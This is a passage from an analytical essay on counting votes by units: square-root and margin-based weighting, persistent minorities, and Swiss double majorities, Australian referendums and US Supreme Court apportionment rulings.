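| Size | Blue, 33–22 | Blue, 42–33 | Yes, 100–20 |

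Square-root weights agree with the pooled majority in two cases out of three, more often than equal weights do here. But they can violate monotonicity too, because a unit's weight still rises as it grows. Suppose A and B start with 13 Blue voters each, and 12 Red voters then move into each of them. Their combined weight rises from 7.2 to 10, just above the 9.95 of the other three districts. Red won with 18 votes against 41, but now loses with 42 against 41.

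The formula also does little to help small communities in a small union. With units of 100, 10 and 10, the large unit has a weight of 10 and the others have about 3.2 each, so the large unit decides everything. When three units decide by a simple majority of weights and there are no ties, either one unit always gets its way or any two can outvote the third, whatever the weights. Maaser and Napel (2007), in *Equal Representation in Two-tier Voting Systems*, warn that weights in proportion to population ignore which units can combine to form a majority, so a unit's weight can be a poor guide to its power.

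More seriously, the formula assumes that people in the same unit are no more alike than people in different units. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, test this assumption for decisions with many possible answers, such as the level of a tax. In their model, each unit's representative wants the policy preferred by its median voter, the one with as many voters on one side of her as on the other. The representatives then cast weighted votes, and the policy with half the total weight on either side wins. The aim is to give every citizen the same influence on that policy.

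If people's opinions are independent, the median of a large unit varies less than that of a small one, because individual differences cancel out. Representatives of large units are therefore usually near the centre, where the decision falls, and this gives them an advantage before any votes are weighted. Weights based on the square root of population compensate for this advantage. But if people in a unit share a leaning that other units lack, that leaning can move the unit's median away from the centre however large the unit is. Equal influence then requires weights close to proportional to population.

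Very little shared opinion is enough to make this difference. In a unit of a million people whose views follow a bell curve, chance moves the median by about 0.00125 of the standard deviation of individual views. A shared leaning with a standard deviation of 0.01 on the same scale is eight times as large. Kurz and colleagues therefore call the square-root result "knife-edged".

The square-root formula is a poor defense of small communities, because it suits units that are no more than random collections of people, and these have the least claim to count as communities. The more a unit is a real community, with a common outlook that sets it apart from the others, the stronger the case for weighting it in proportion to its population.

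The European Union has since tried to respect both states and citizens. Most decisions in its Council now need the support of at least 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the union's population. Peters (2020), in *Justifying Inequality as Equality*, studies how German governments argued for this kind of rule between 1995 and 2008. They presented it as equal treatment of both states and citizens, since each state would count equally in one test and each citizen in the other. But the reform gave the large states more power, and Germany most of all. According to Peters, it increased inequality among governments, and also among citizens if their power is measured through their governments.

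A rule with two equal counts can have this effect because the old weights were already a compromise. Kurz and colleagues report that under those weights Germany had 8.2 percent of the Council votes and 15.9 percent of the population, while Malta had 0.9 percent of the votes and 0.1 percent of the population. Across the union, the weights roughly followed the square root of population. The new population test counts Germany in full, and the new test by states counts Malta the same as Germany. The two tests depart from the square root in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect the departures to cancel out. Whether this is a loss depends again on how far Europeans divide by country, because the square root was the wrong standard if they mostly do.

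The double majority also keeps the bloc vote. When a government votes Yes, its whole population counts towards the 65 percent, including everyone who opposes the proposal. Like any concurrent majority, the double majority makes it easier to block a proposal than to pass one.

### Weighting by margin of victory

Wodak (2023), in *The Democratic Imperative to Make Margins Matter*, proposes that each district still elect a representative in the ordinary way, but that representatives' votes in the legislature have different weights so that the districts' margins count.

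Each party first gets a share of the legislature's total weight equal to its share of all the votes. It then divides that weight among its winning candidates in proportion to their margins of victory. If the total weight equals the number of representatives, this produces the weights of about 1.7 and 0.55 from the first section, so Blue controls the legislature although Red won more districts.

This avoids both sides of the dilemma. A vote adds the same amount to a party's total wherever the voter lives, and extra votes for a party never reduce its share. Districts keep their own representatives, and parties would have a reason to campaign in places where they are sure to win or lose. Wodak worries that they would also have more reason to keep opponents from voting there. A party that wins no district gets no weight, because it has no representative to cast its votes. With only two parties,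 this can never happen to the party with more votes.

The harm to communities is clearest in Wodak's own calculations for the United States Senate of 2021–2023, where he measures each senator's margin as a share of the state's votes. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who barely won her seat, would have had 0.007 of a vote, while John Hoeven of North Dakota, who won by 61.5 percentage points, would have had 1.994. Hawaii's two senators would have had 5.7 votes between them and Georgia's two 0.19, about a thirtieth as many, although Georgia has around seven times Hawaii's population.

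Georgia would get so little weight under Wodak's system because Georgians disagree with each other. That makes sense if a senator's job is to pass on the strength of support for a party, but not if she speaks for Georgia, which is no less a state when its people are divided. Communities often need a representative most when they are divided, since a narrow majority may have to speak for people who voted the other way.

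He could measure margins by the number of votes instead, which would favour senators from large states, but close results would still count for little. A small state also could not rely on its senators to change which party controls the chamber, because the national vote decides that in the first step.

The American Constitution gives each senator one vote and guarantees each state "equal suffrage in the Senate", which appears to rule out the scheme. Wodak suggests that the scheme might survive because margins change from one election to the next and don't follow population, so no state would face an entrenched disadvantage. But some states have favoured the same party heavily for decades. Even if every state took a turn at having a fifth of a vote, that would be far from what small states understood by equal suffrage.

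To count margins without penalising divided communities, one could return to giving every community the same fixed weight and splitting it in proportion to its votes. Georgia would then have as much weight as Hawaii, divided almost evenly between the parties. This rule satisfies monotonicity, because extra votes can never hurt the side they support. But it still goes against the pooled majority in the example with units of 100, 10 and 10, and the small communities would need a strong reason for that.

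## Persistent minorities

Small communities have a better claim to extra influence if they would otherwise keep losing. A persistent minority is a stable group that loses most of the votes on questions that matter to it. Its members may have equal votes and still rarely get their way. Some philosophers use this problem to defend counting by units without claiming that communities are parties to a union. They argue from equality among individuals, which is also the starting point of the case against inversions.

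Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, give an extreme example. A jurisdiction with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters regularly holds a referendum on white supremacy. Every white voter always votes for it and every black voter against it. The black voters clearly have a complaint, but it is less clear whether the voting rule itself wrongs them.

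### The power of numbers

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh thinks the rule is part of the problem. His argument in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) goes roughly as follows.

1. Majoritarians defend majority rule on the ground that it gives everyone equal power over decisions.
2. They measure this power *a priori*, which leaves out how people are likely to vote.
3. In practice, people with the same language, race or class often want the same things, and someone who can expect many others to vote with her has more power because of it.
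4. So members of a persistent majority have more power than members of a persistent minority, even though their votes count equally.
5. Equality can therefore require unequal procedures, such as federalism, to make up the difference.

An old objection to the third step is that if other people happen to want what you want, you may just be lucky. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, answers that luck and power differ in what would happen if you wanted something else. He imagines a business owner who can't move abroad. The government keeps taxes low because other owners would leave if it raised them, so this owner gets low taxes without doing anything. If owners came to want better schools and higher taxes to pay for them, the government would raise taxes, and this owner would get his way again. By contrast, someone with clean tap water merely benefits, because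 the tap wouldn't supply kombucha if she came to prefer it. Members of a persistent majority seem more like the owner.

Abizadeh also argues that a vote can give the voter power without being decisive. If three people push a car that any two of them could move, nobody's push is necessary, but all three help to move it. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) turns this idea into a formal measure that gives some credit to votes that helped the winning side without deciding the result.

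### Majority rule with representatives

Abizadeh also argues that majoritarianism becomes incoherent once voters elect representatives to decide for them. According to a critical blog post, *Abizadeh on Majoritarianism* (2021), he thinks that in such a two-stage system, giving voters as much *a priori* power as possible often conflicts with giving them equal power.

The earlier union of three countries, with three, one and one inhabitants, shows how this can happen. If the countries count equally, each person in the large country has a one-in-four chance of deciding the result, and each person in a small country has a one-in-two chance. The five people's chances add up to 1.75. The union could equalise them by drawing lots so that the large country decides alone a third of the time. Everyone would then have a one-in-three chance, but the total would fall to 1.67.

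Pooling the votes avoids the conflict. Each of the five people then has a chance of three in eight, for a total of 1.875, so power is equal and its total is greater. The blog post therefore attributes the conflict to the division into units, not to the use of representatives. This seems right, since a country can elect a whole parliament from national party lists without dividing its voters. Even where a country needs districts, having to trade one aim against another doesn't make majoritarianism incoherent.

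### Is it really voting power?

Ingham and Kolodny attack the main argument by measuring a person's voting power by what would have happened if she had voted differently. If a black voter had voted Yes, she would have contributed to the result almost exactly as much as a white voter did. If a white voter had voted No, he would have lost. So the two have virtually equal power, even when votes that weren't decisive get some credit for the result.

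The white voter has more power only if we assume that whatever led him to vote No would also have led other white voters to change sides, without any persuasion from him. Ingham and Kolodny think this is the wrong way to measure power. Suppose a boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union, so nobody does. If one worker had voted for it, perhaps the reason would have been that the boss never made the threat, in which case the others would have voted for it too and the union would have won. By this reasoning, every frightened worker has the power to help bring in the union. That is plainly false, because the threat prevents them from doing so.

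They also describe a case in which a member of the minority has more voting power than a member of the majority. Of five voters, 4 and 5 always oppose voter 1, while 2 and 3 vote together and sometimes side with her. If they do so one time in five, she loses 80 percent of the time. Her vote is decisive whenever they side with her, but voter 5's vote is never decisive, because his side has either four votes or two. Abizadeh's measure gives a decisive vote a score of 1, a vote on a winning side of four a score of 3/4, and a vote on a winning side of five a score of 3/5. When voter 1 supports a proposal, the expected scores are as follows.

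| | If she or he votes Yes | If she or he votes No |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1, usually in the minority | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Voter 5, usually in the majority | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Demanding equal power of this kind would also be odd. Swing voters have more of it than loyal party voters, and few people think this wrongs the loyal ones.

The argument's coverage of minorities is also a problem. Abizadeh doesn't want to give libertarians or Bolsheviks extra votes just because they always lose, so he limits the argument to groups defined by social position. Ingham and Kolodny see no good reason for this limit. If a million people always vote as the Bolshevik leaders advise and two million always vote the opposite way, the Bolsheviks lack the power of numbers just as much as an ethnic minority does.

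Abizadeh's later paper suggests a way to answer the first of these objections, because it allows that people can have power without doing anything. The owner who can't move has power because policy changes with what people in his position want. The same may be true of a white voter. But this makes the disagreement partly about the word "power". Everyone accepts that the majority reliably gets its way and the minority doesn't. If we don't call this an inequality of power, we need another explanation of why it is unfair.

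### Equality that people can see

Ingham and Kolodny mention three other possible complaints without developing them: that the minority's preferences repeatedly go unsatisfied, that the resulting policies oppress its members, and that the minority as a group has less power than the majority as a group.

Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* offers another account, based on public equality, the requirement that people can see they count as equals. *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* explains that a democratic assembly meets this requirement by giving each person an equal say. Christiano thinks that creating a persistent minority weakens a democracy's authority. This makes sense if people have an equal say on paper but can't find any important decision that it affected.

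Christiano's principle also helps separate two wrongs in the example of white supremacy. He holds that violations of basic rights lie beyond a democracy's authority, so the policy would be wrong even if black voters won every other vote. But a minority can have a complaint even when no single decision violates anyone's rights. A country has to choose its public holidays, the language of its road signs and the history its schools teach. If a majority of 70 percent always follows its own customs, the other 30 percent can reasonably doubt that the country treats them as equals, even if the majority makes each choice in good faith.

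The blog post answers that democracy means self-government by the majority and does not guarantee anyone kind treatment. That may be a correct use of the word, but it offers no reason for the people who always lose to accept the results.

In *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution to the problem*, Stojanović (2026) replies to Abizadeh that majority rule can solve the problem by itself. Under certain conditions, he argues, nobody would always lose if frequent referendums were decided by simple majority. People have many identities, so a farmer from a linguistic minority may vote with other farmers one month and with other speakers of her language the next. This is a good reason not to assume that every ethnic minority is a persistent one. But the farmer may win on milk prices and still lose every vote about her children's schools, and if the schools matter much more to her,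 she still has a persistent minority's complaint.

### Whether counting by units helps

Suppose 99 people live in three units of 33, and 30 of them belong to a persistent minority. Carrying a unit takes 17 votes, so carrying two takes at least 34. The minority therefore can't win by itself, wherever its members live.

| Votes on the minority's side | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | All votes | Result by units |
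|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority alone, spread evenly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | Loses 3–0 |
| Minority alone, mostly in unit 1 | 17 | 13 | 0 | 30 | Loses 2–1 |
| Minority alone, all in unit 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Loses 2–1 |
| All in unit 1, with 17 allies in unit 2 | 30 | 17 | 0 | 47 | Wins 2–1 |
| All in unit 1, with 10 allies in each other unit | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 | Loses 2–1 |

When a minority has allies, counting by units may help or hurt it. In the fourth row, the minority needs only 17 allies to win, whereas it would need 20 in a pooled vote. In the last row, it has 20 allies, and so more than half of all the votes, but loses because the allies live in different units. This result is also an inversion, and it hurts the minority that counting by units is supposed to protect.

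Smaller units can change who wins. If the same 99 people live in 11 units of nine, the minority of 30 could have five members in each of six units and win by six units to five. But if the two groups disagree on everything, the other 69 people will then lose every vote. Giving equal weight to the units of 100, 10 and 10 creates the same risk. If persistent defeat is objectionable for a minority, it is hard to justify imposing it on a larger group.

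So the minority needs something else, such as allies, a veto or control of its own affairs. *How to Justify Democracy to the "Constant Losers"*, a student thesis, argues that the minority's voice in politics matters most. That voice might win it the 17 or 20 allies, but can't guarantee them.

Self-rule is a more reliable remedy, and Da Silva also uses persistent minorities to argue for federalism. If all 30 minority voters live in unit 1, self-rule lets them win a local vote 30 to 3 and run their schools. Under shared rule with one vote per unit, they still lose 2–1 in the central government. Abizadeh's argument may therefore support federalism but not the part that produces inversions.

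### New minorities

Self-rule creates minorities of its own. The three outsiders in unit 1 may now lose every vote about schools, which still seems better than 30 people losing, as before. But this improvement depends on where the minority lives. If 17 of its members live in unit 1 and 13 in unit 2, 29 people lose under self-rule, 16 outsiders in unit 1 and the 13 minority members in unit 2. If the minority is spread evenly across the units, all 30 members still lose.

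*Abizadeh on Majoritarianism* mentions the possibility of a French-speaking region in Ontario, where English speakers would probably become a new minority. *When Should the Majority Rule?* says that federalism protects the interests of local majorities, who aren't always the people who most need protection. For much of American history, white majorities in the southern states used their self-government to keep black citizens from voting. Black southerners needed help from the national majority, but state autonomy hindered it.

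### Which inversions the argument could justify

The argument can justify an inversion that protects a group which otherwise regularly loses on what matters most to it, if the vote is about one of those things. Suppose the 30 speak their own language and all live in unit 1. A proposal would end teaching in that language, and 17 people in unit 2 join them in opposing it. The proposal gets 52 votes to 47 but fails by two units to one. If the 30 have lost every earlier vote about their language, they can give the 52 a good reason for this result. They couldn't if the vote were about harbour fees and they had no special interest in harbours.

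Most inversions don't fit this description. In Wodak's five equal districts, nothing suggests that Red's supporters are more than the smaller party. In the original example of 100, 10 and 10, eight of the 20 people in the small units voted with the majority, so those units don't contain a united minority. The small American states aren't united either. Vermont and Wyoming regularly back opposite candidates for president, so giving both extra electors doesn't protect a group that keeps losing.

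Even when an inversion protects a persistent minority, that protection depends on where the minority's allies live. A rule that protects the group directly would be easier to justify.

### Other protections

One option is a veto limited to certain subjects. The 30 could then block changes to the language of their schools without needing allies, but they couldn't block changes to harbour fees. If the veto belongs to the group rather than to a unit, it can protect members wherever they live, but someone has to decide who belongs to the group. Someone also has to decide which subjects the veto covers, and if the majority decides, it can exclude the ones that matter to the group. A veto also can't repeal a bad law that the group already lives under.

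The right form of protection may depend on the group's size. *Ethnic Groups' Access to State Power and Group Size* (2020), a study of who holds executive power, suggests that large minorities may need supermajority rules or guaranteed representation, and small ones reserved seats or vetoes. In the example of 99 voters, a two-thirds rule requires 66 votes, so the 69 can still pass whatever they like. A rule requiring 70 would let the 30 block a proposal. Protecting a group of five in the same way would require a threshold of 95 votes, which would let any five people block anything, so a veto reserved for that group would do much less damage.

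Another option is to give the minority influence in proportion to its numbers. Proportional representation isn't enough, because 30 seats out of 99 still lose to 69, and the minority needs to win some of the decisions. One method is to give everyone ten votes to distribute across ten questions. If the 69 spread theirs evenly, they cast 69 votes on each question. The 30 have 300 votes, so they can put 100 on each of three questions and win those three. This method overrides the ordinary majority on three questions, but it treats every voter alike and lets the minority choose the questions it cares about most. It also gives Bolsheviks the same opportunity as a linguistic minority, so nobody has to decide which groups deserve help. However, the majority may guess which questions the minority has chosen, and its 690 votes are enough to put 101 on each of those three and still win the other seven.

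Entrenched rights work without a list of groups or a favourable distribution of voters. A right to schooling in one's own language, wherever enough families want it, could help members of the minority outside unit 1 as well as the outsiders within it. On Christiano's view, such limits on the majority needn't be undemocratic, since the same principle of public equality grounds both democracy and liberal rights. *The Limits of Democratic Authority* (Ten 2011) lists freedom of conscience, private pursuits and association among the rights Christiano means. These rights protect people from some of the worst things a majority can do, but they don't settle where to build a dam or which events a national museum should commemorate. A minority that loses every vote on such questions will still want some part in deciding them.

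## Blocking a majority and imposing a minority's choice

Some inversions block a change that most voters want, while others impose a law or a president that most voters rejected. Many people object less to the first kind, which helps defenders of concurrent majority rules like those in Switzerland and Australia, since these rules can only block change.

Suppose the units of 100, 10 and 10 have a law that closes every shop on Sundays. A proposal to repeal it gets 68 votes to 52 but loses in both small units, so under a concurrent majority the law stays. Now suppose there is no such law, and a proposal to introduce one gets 52 votes to 68 but wins in both small units. If a majority of units is enough, it passes. In both cases, the shops are closed on Sundays although 68 people want them open. Why should those people mind more when the law is new?

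### Why a block may be milder

A block works somewhat like a supermajority rule. Many clubs need two thirds of their members to change the rules, and when a change fails with 60 percent support, members don't usually conclude that the other 40 percent now run the club. Kolodny thinks such a rule can be compatible with equality because the same high threshold applies to everyone. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Gordon v. Lance* (1971), when it upheld a West Virginia rule that required 60 percent approval for certain bonds and taxes. A school bond had failed with 51.55 percent of the vote, but the Court found no identifiable group that the rule disadvantaged.

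A power to block is also more limited than a power to impose, because it can only preserve existing laws. If the units decide alone, the small units can pass any law they like, and the 68 can't repeal it without winning over one of those units.

People also make plans around existing law. A high bar for repeal gives some protection to someone who bought a flat above a shop because the Sunday law kept it quiet, while someone who only hoped for such a law hasn't relied on one.

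### When the existing law is the grievance

One reply is that existing law is also a choice. Somebody enacted the Sunday law, and the police enforce it against the 68 just as they would enforce a new law.

Suppose a drafting error makes the law expire at midnight on Monday. The small units can keep the law if the union votes on Monday, but if it votes on Tuesday, the law's supporters have to pass it again, and the 68 can stop them. Nobody has changed sides, and the woman in the quiet flat has relied on the law just as much on Tuesday. Reliance therefore can't fully explain why her side should win on Monday and lose on Tuesday.

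This reply is most convincing when the people who suffer under a law had no part in making it. If an earlier constitution let a minority impose a law, that minority can keep it in force permanently just by blocking its repeal. The law then continues to oppress people even though the minority has imposed nothing new.

Rejecting a proposal can also change the status quo. The Swiss constitution lets the federal government levy its income tax and value-added tax only until the end of 2035, and extending that date requires a constitutional amendment. If most voters approved an extension but most cantons rejected it, Switzerland would lose its main federal taxes, even though the cantons had formally only blocked an amendment. When drafters give a law an expiry date, they require those who want to keep it, rather than those who want to end it, to win the extra majority later.

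Blocking a law is still usually milder than imposing one, because a minority that can only block cannot enact its own choice, and because the majority can often live with the existing law while it tries again. But when the existing law is a serious wrong, people who block its repeal need as good a reason as people who impose a new law.

### Switzerland's double majority

Swiss voters decide ordinary laws by simple majority. According to ch.ch's official guide, *Popular majority and majority of the cantons*, constitutional amendments and certain important treaties also need a majority of the cantons. A canton votes Yes if most of its voters do. Twenty cantons have one vote each and six former half-cantons have half a vote, for a total of 23, so a proposal needs at least 12.

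The rule dates from 1848. Swissinfo's *Switzerland is not unique in its double majority system* traces it to the civil war that Catholic conservatives had just lost to the Liberals and Radicals. The winners founded the federal state and used the cantonal majority to assure the small Catholic cantons that the larger ones would not dictate to them.

The 1848 constitution won about 73 percent of the vote and 15½ of the 22 cantonal votes. Most of the cantons that rejected it had lost the war, and they had to join anyway. So it would be odd to defend the rule as a term of a founding agreement. The defeated cantons' better argument was that they could expect to become a persistent minority.

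The 2020 Responsible Business Initiative, by contrast, won 50.7 percent of the vote, a lead of about 37,500 votes, but failed because it won only 8½ cantonal votes. It would have made companies based in Switzerland liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their business abroad.

The result did not protect Switzerland's language minorities, since Italian-speaking Ticino and most of the mainly French-speaking cantons voted Yes. The initiative did not single out small cantons either. Zug, where the mining company Glencore has its headquarters, had much at stake and voted No, but Geneva, a large centre of commodity trading, voted Yes.

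The people with the most serious grievance may have been those living near mines and plantations abroad, who had no vote. For them, the existing law was the problem. When the initiative failed, parliament's weaker alternative could take effect, which required companies to report on their conduct. In 2025 campaigners submitted a new initiative. This gives some support to the milder view, because the majority could try again, but it does little for someone whose water a mine polluted in the meantime.

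#### How often the cantons block a majority

The 2020 initiative was only the second popular initiative, after one in 1955, to win the popular vote but fail in the cantons. Swissinfo uses this to play down the result, but the count leaves out amendments proposed by parliament, which need the same double majority. Eight of those have failed in the same way.

| Year | Proposal | Voters in favour | Cantonal votes in favour |
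|---|---|---|---|
| 1866 | Weights and measures | 50.4% | 9½ of 22 |
| 1955 | Protection of tenants and consumers | 50.2% | 7 of 22 |
| 1970 | Federal finances | 55.4% | 9 of 22 |
| 1973 | Education | 52.8% | 10½ of 22 |
| 1975 | Economic policy | 52.8% | 11 of 22 |
| 1983 | Energy | 50.9% | 11 of 23 |
| 1994 | Promotion of culture | 51.0% | 11 of 23 |
| 1994 | Easier naturalisation for young foreigners | 52.8% | 10 of 23 |
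| 2013 | Family policy | 54.3% | 10 of 23 |
| 2020 | Responsible business | 50.7% | 8½ of 23 |

It did not happen again between 2021 and the end of 2025. Ten cases since 1848 is not many, but eight of them have come since 1970. A count of failed votes also misses any proposals that politicians never put forward because they expected the cantons to reject them.

The 1994 naturalisation vote is the clearest case in which the existing law was itself the grievance. The proposal would have made it easier for young people who had grown up in Switzerland to become Swiss, but they could not vote on it. A similar proposal lost the popular vote in 2004, so the cantons caused only part of the delay after 1994. In 2017, voters and cantons approved a narrower version for the grandchildren of immigrants.

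At least four proposals have won the cantons but lost the popular vote. An asylum initiative in 2002 won 12½ cantonal votes with 49.9 percent of the popular vote, and an initiative on the taxation of married couples in 2016 won 16½ with 49.2 percent. If the cantons had decided alone, both would have become part of the constitution against the wishes of most voters, but they failed because the double majority rule also requires a popular majority.

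#### Is it really like a supermajority?

In 2014 an initiative to limit immigration passed with 50.3 percent of the vote and 14½ cantonal votes. In 2020 the Responsible Business Initiative won a larger share of the vote but failed. No supermajority rule could produce this pair of results. With a threshold of 50.5 percent, for example, the first initiative would have failed and the second would have passed.

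The double majority therefore makes change difficult, especially for voters in populous cantons. According to Swissinfo, a vote in Appenzell Innerrhoden, the smallest canton, carries 40 times the weight of a vote in Zurich. Blocking a change may be milder than imposing a law, but the complaint about unequal votes applies to both.

Swissinfo lists several ideas for reform. One would let a proposal skip the cantonal majority if more than 55 percent of voters approved it. Of the ten proposals in the table, only the 1970 proposal on federal finances would have passed under this rule. Other ideas include giving large cantons three votes and medium-sized ones two, or abolishing the cantonal majority altogether. All of these reforms would change the constitution, so they would themselves need a majority of the cantons.

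### The agreements with the European Union

The Swiss are debating whether a package of agreements with the European Union should require a double majority. The package would update existing agreements and add new ones on electricity, health and food safety. The government wants an optional referendum, in which a simple majority of voters would be enough.

The Council of States, the parliamentary chamber that represents the cantons, rejected the government's plan on 30 September 2026 by 23 votes to 17, with three abstentions, according to cash.ch's *EU-Paket soll laut Ständerat Volk und Ständen vorgelegt werden*. It chose instead a special mandatory referendum with a double majority and no change to the constitution. It also approved a separate bill that would secure the treaties through a constitutional amendment, which would need a double majority too. Blunschi (2026) reports in *Ständerat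 bleibt bei Bilateralen III auf Kurs* that the chamber clearly approved the treaties themselves. Some members must therefore have supported both the treaties and the double-majority requirement.

The larger chamber, the National Council, has not yet decided, and two of its committees have given it opposite advice. On 16 November the committee responsible for constitutional matters voted 14 to 11 for the double majority, as cash.ch's *Nationalratskommission will Volks- und Ständemehr für EU-Paket* reports. Two days later the foreign affairs committee, which leads on the package, voted 15 to 10 for a simple majority. According to cash.ch's *Federführende Nationalratskommission gegen Ständemehr beim EU-Paket*, the full chamber will debate the question in December, but parliament can't finish its work on the package before the end of the year, and the popular vote will probably not be held until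 2028. The European Parliament approved the agreements on 25 November by 584 votes to 13, with 60 abstentions, according to Moneycab's *Bilaterale Verträge mit Schweiz erhalten breite Unterstützung vom EU-Parlament*.

The choice of rule could decide the result. As a rule of thumb, a proposal needs about 55 percent of the vote to carry enough cantons, according to Blick's *EU-Debatte*. For these agreements, new calculations reported in Kleinschmidt's *Neue Zahlen zu den Bilateralen III* (2026) put the figure close to 58 percent.

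Everyone in the debate knows roughly which rule would help which side. Andrea Caroni, a member of the Council of States, argued that a double majority would strengthen the treaties' legitimacy and settle doubts about whether they are constitutional. His colleague Tiana Angelina Moser called the demand arbitrary and purely political, and Daniel Jositsch thought it a childish trick. Moser and Jositsch may be right about some supporters' motives, but a simple majority also suits a government that wants its treaties to pass.

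One committee considered but rejected having voters and cantons decide on the Kompass initiative before the vote on the package. The initiative demands a mandatory referendum on treaties with the European Union, and the result would have determined which voting rule applied to the package.

The cantons' claim would be strongest if the agreements took powers away from them. Supporters of the double majority say the package fundamentally changes the Swiss legal order, because Switzerland would regularly adopt new European rules without a full vote on them. Opponents reply that the package requires no constitutional amendment and that earlier packages of agreements did not need a cantonal majority. There may also be more direct ways to protect the cantons. The committee that rejected the double majority voted unanimously to strengthen the cantons' role in decisions about adopting European law.

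A cantonal No would also not guarantee the status quo that some No voters want to keep. The existing agreements depend on the European Union as well as Switzerland, and they will gradually lose their value if both sides stop updating them.

### Five Australian referendums

Australia has six states, and a constitutional amendment needs a majority in at least four of them as well as a national majority. By the end of 2023, Australians had voted on 45 proposals and approved eight. Five of the rejected proposals had won a national majority, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's figures.

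| Year | Proposal | Voters in favour | States in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | National control of aviation | 53.56% | 2 |
| 1946 | Organised marketing of farm products | 50.57% | 3 |
| 1946 | Industrial employment | 50.30% | 3 |
| 1977 | Simultaneous elections for both houses | 62.22% | 3 |
| 1984 | Terms of senators | 50.64% | 2 |

These cases support the federalist argument better than the Swiss vote of 2020 does. The first three proposals would have given the national parliament powers that it lacked or shared with the states. The last two concerned the timing of Senate elections. Every original state has the same number of seats in the Senate, and opponents argued that the changes would weaken it. All five proposals arguably affected the terms of the union, where the states have the strongest claim to a separate vote.

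It is harder to see these defeats as small states resisting large ones. In 1937 New South Wales, the most populous state, voted No, while Queensland voted Yes. The 1977 defeat is difficult to defend even with the Senate in mind, because more than three fifths of voters supported the change.

These blocks mostly had modest effects. After the 1937 vote, the states passed their own laws to apply common air regulations, so aviation rules did not keep varying from state to state. After the 1977 vote, elections for the two houses could still fall on different days, but this harmed few Australians. The 62 percent who voted for the 1977 proposal would have had a much stronger complaint if it had been meant to end a serious injustice.

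Australia's constitution also has a narrower protection. An amendment that reduces a state's share of seats in parliament or changes its borders needs a majority in that state. This gives a veto to the state most affected, however the other states vote, but it doesn't give Tasmania extra weight on a question such as aviation.

### Presidential elections as impositions

The American presidential elections of 2000 and 2016 are different because somebody has to become president. In 2000 Al Gore won the national vote and George W. Bush took office. In 2016 Hillary Clinton led by about 2.87 million votes and Donald Trump took office. (Neither Gore nor Clinton had more than half of all votes, but both had more than half of those cast for the two main candidates.)

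In both years the states imposed a president rather than merely stopping a change. When they kept Clinton out, they put Trump in office, with powers over everyone who had voted against him. A presidential election has no existing law to fall back on, so any advantage for one side's voters helps to impose its candidate. The comparison with supermajority rules therefore doesn't help here. A country can require two thirds to change its constitution and leave it as it is if the vote falls short, but if it requires two thirds to elect a president, it must also decide what happens when no candidate gets them.

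### How the US Supreme Court drew its lines

The Supreme Court can't strike down the Electoral College, because the Constitution establishes it. But some states once copied the idea for their own elections, and the Court had to decide whether the Fourteenth Amendment allowed this. The amendment bars states from denying anyone the equal protection of the laws.

Georgia counted votes by county in Democratic primaries for statewide office. The candidate who won a county took all its units, and the candidate with the most units usually won the nomination. In *Gray v. Sanders* (1963), the Court compared the smallest county, Echols, which had two units for 1,876 people, with the largest, Fulton, which had six units for 556,326 people. One resident of Echols therefore had as much influence as 99 residents of Fulton.

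The Court struck the system down by eight votes to one and said that fairer weights would not have been enough. If a candidate wins 6,000 of the 10,000 votes in a county and takes all its units, the other 4,000 votes are "counted only for the purpose of being discarded". The ruling therefore rejected, for a statewide office, both unequal county weights and giving all of a county's units to its winner. The Electoral College has both features, but Justice Douglas wrote that the founders had adopted it for particular historical reasons, which did not justify a state in copying it.

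#### The federal analogy

*Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) concerned Alabama's legislature, which had not redrawn its districts since 1901. Jefferson County, with more than 600,000 people, had one senator, and so did Lowndes County, with 15,417. Districts with 25.1 percent of the state's population could elect a majority of the Senate. Because a candidate could win a district with just over half its votes, about an eighth of the state's voters could have elected that majority if turnout was similar everywhere.

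One reform plan would have given each of Alabama's 67 counties one senator, just as states have equal representation in the US Senate. The 34 smallest counties, which together had fewer people than Jefferson County, would then have had a majority in the state senate. Chief Justice Warren, who wrote that "legislators represent people, not trees or acres," thought the comparison with the US Senate irrelevant. The original states had been independent before they joined together, and equal representation in the Senate was part of the bargain. Counties had never been sovereign; Alabama had created them to help carry out its own work.

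This is the founding-agreement argument again, which Warren uses to show that the counties had no such agreement. It explains why a state needs a better reason to copy the US Senate than the fact that the Senate exists. Warren didn't need to defend the Senate itself, because the Constitution sets its form.

The Court also objected to letting a minority block bills. It said that even if the other house represented people equally, so that the county senators could stop bills but never pass one alone, the likely result was "frustration of the majority will through minority veto". That concern fit Alabama well. Its constitution called for new districts every ten years, but the legislators who would have had to draw them owed their seats to the old ones. For 60 years, a minority could keep people in growing counties under the old arrangement by not redrawing the districts.

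#### A majority that chose unequal districts

On the same day, the Court decided *Lucas v. Forty-Fourth General Assembly of Colorado* (1964), a harder case. In 1962 Colorado's voters had approved a plan for a lower house based on population and a senate that gave extra weight to thinly populated areas. The plan passed by 305,700 votes to 172,725, with a majority in every county. Voters also rejected, by 311,749 to 149,822, a rival plan to base both houses on population. Under the plan they chose, counties with 33.2 percent of the population could elect a majority of the senate.

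The Court struck this down too, by six votes to three. Warren wrote that a majority could not vote away an individual's right to an equally weighted vote. Voters also had a limited choice, because the rival plan kept countywide elections for many legislators from large counties, which some people disliked for other reasons.

Justice Stewart, in dissent, would have accepted a plan that made sense in light of the state's needs and did not systematically frustrate the majority. Colorado has a strong case on this test, because its voters could amend the state constitution by popular initiative, which needed only a simple statewide majority. The favoured counties therefore could not have kept the plan if a majority later regretted it.

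That makes Colorado's arrangement less troubling than Alabama's, where the legislature obstructed reform. But Warren was right that the majority's consent doesn't answer everyone's objections. The 172,725 people who voted No had not agreed to a weaker vote, and neither had people who moved to Denver the following year.

#### Two electorates in one county

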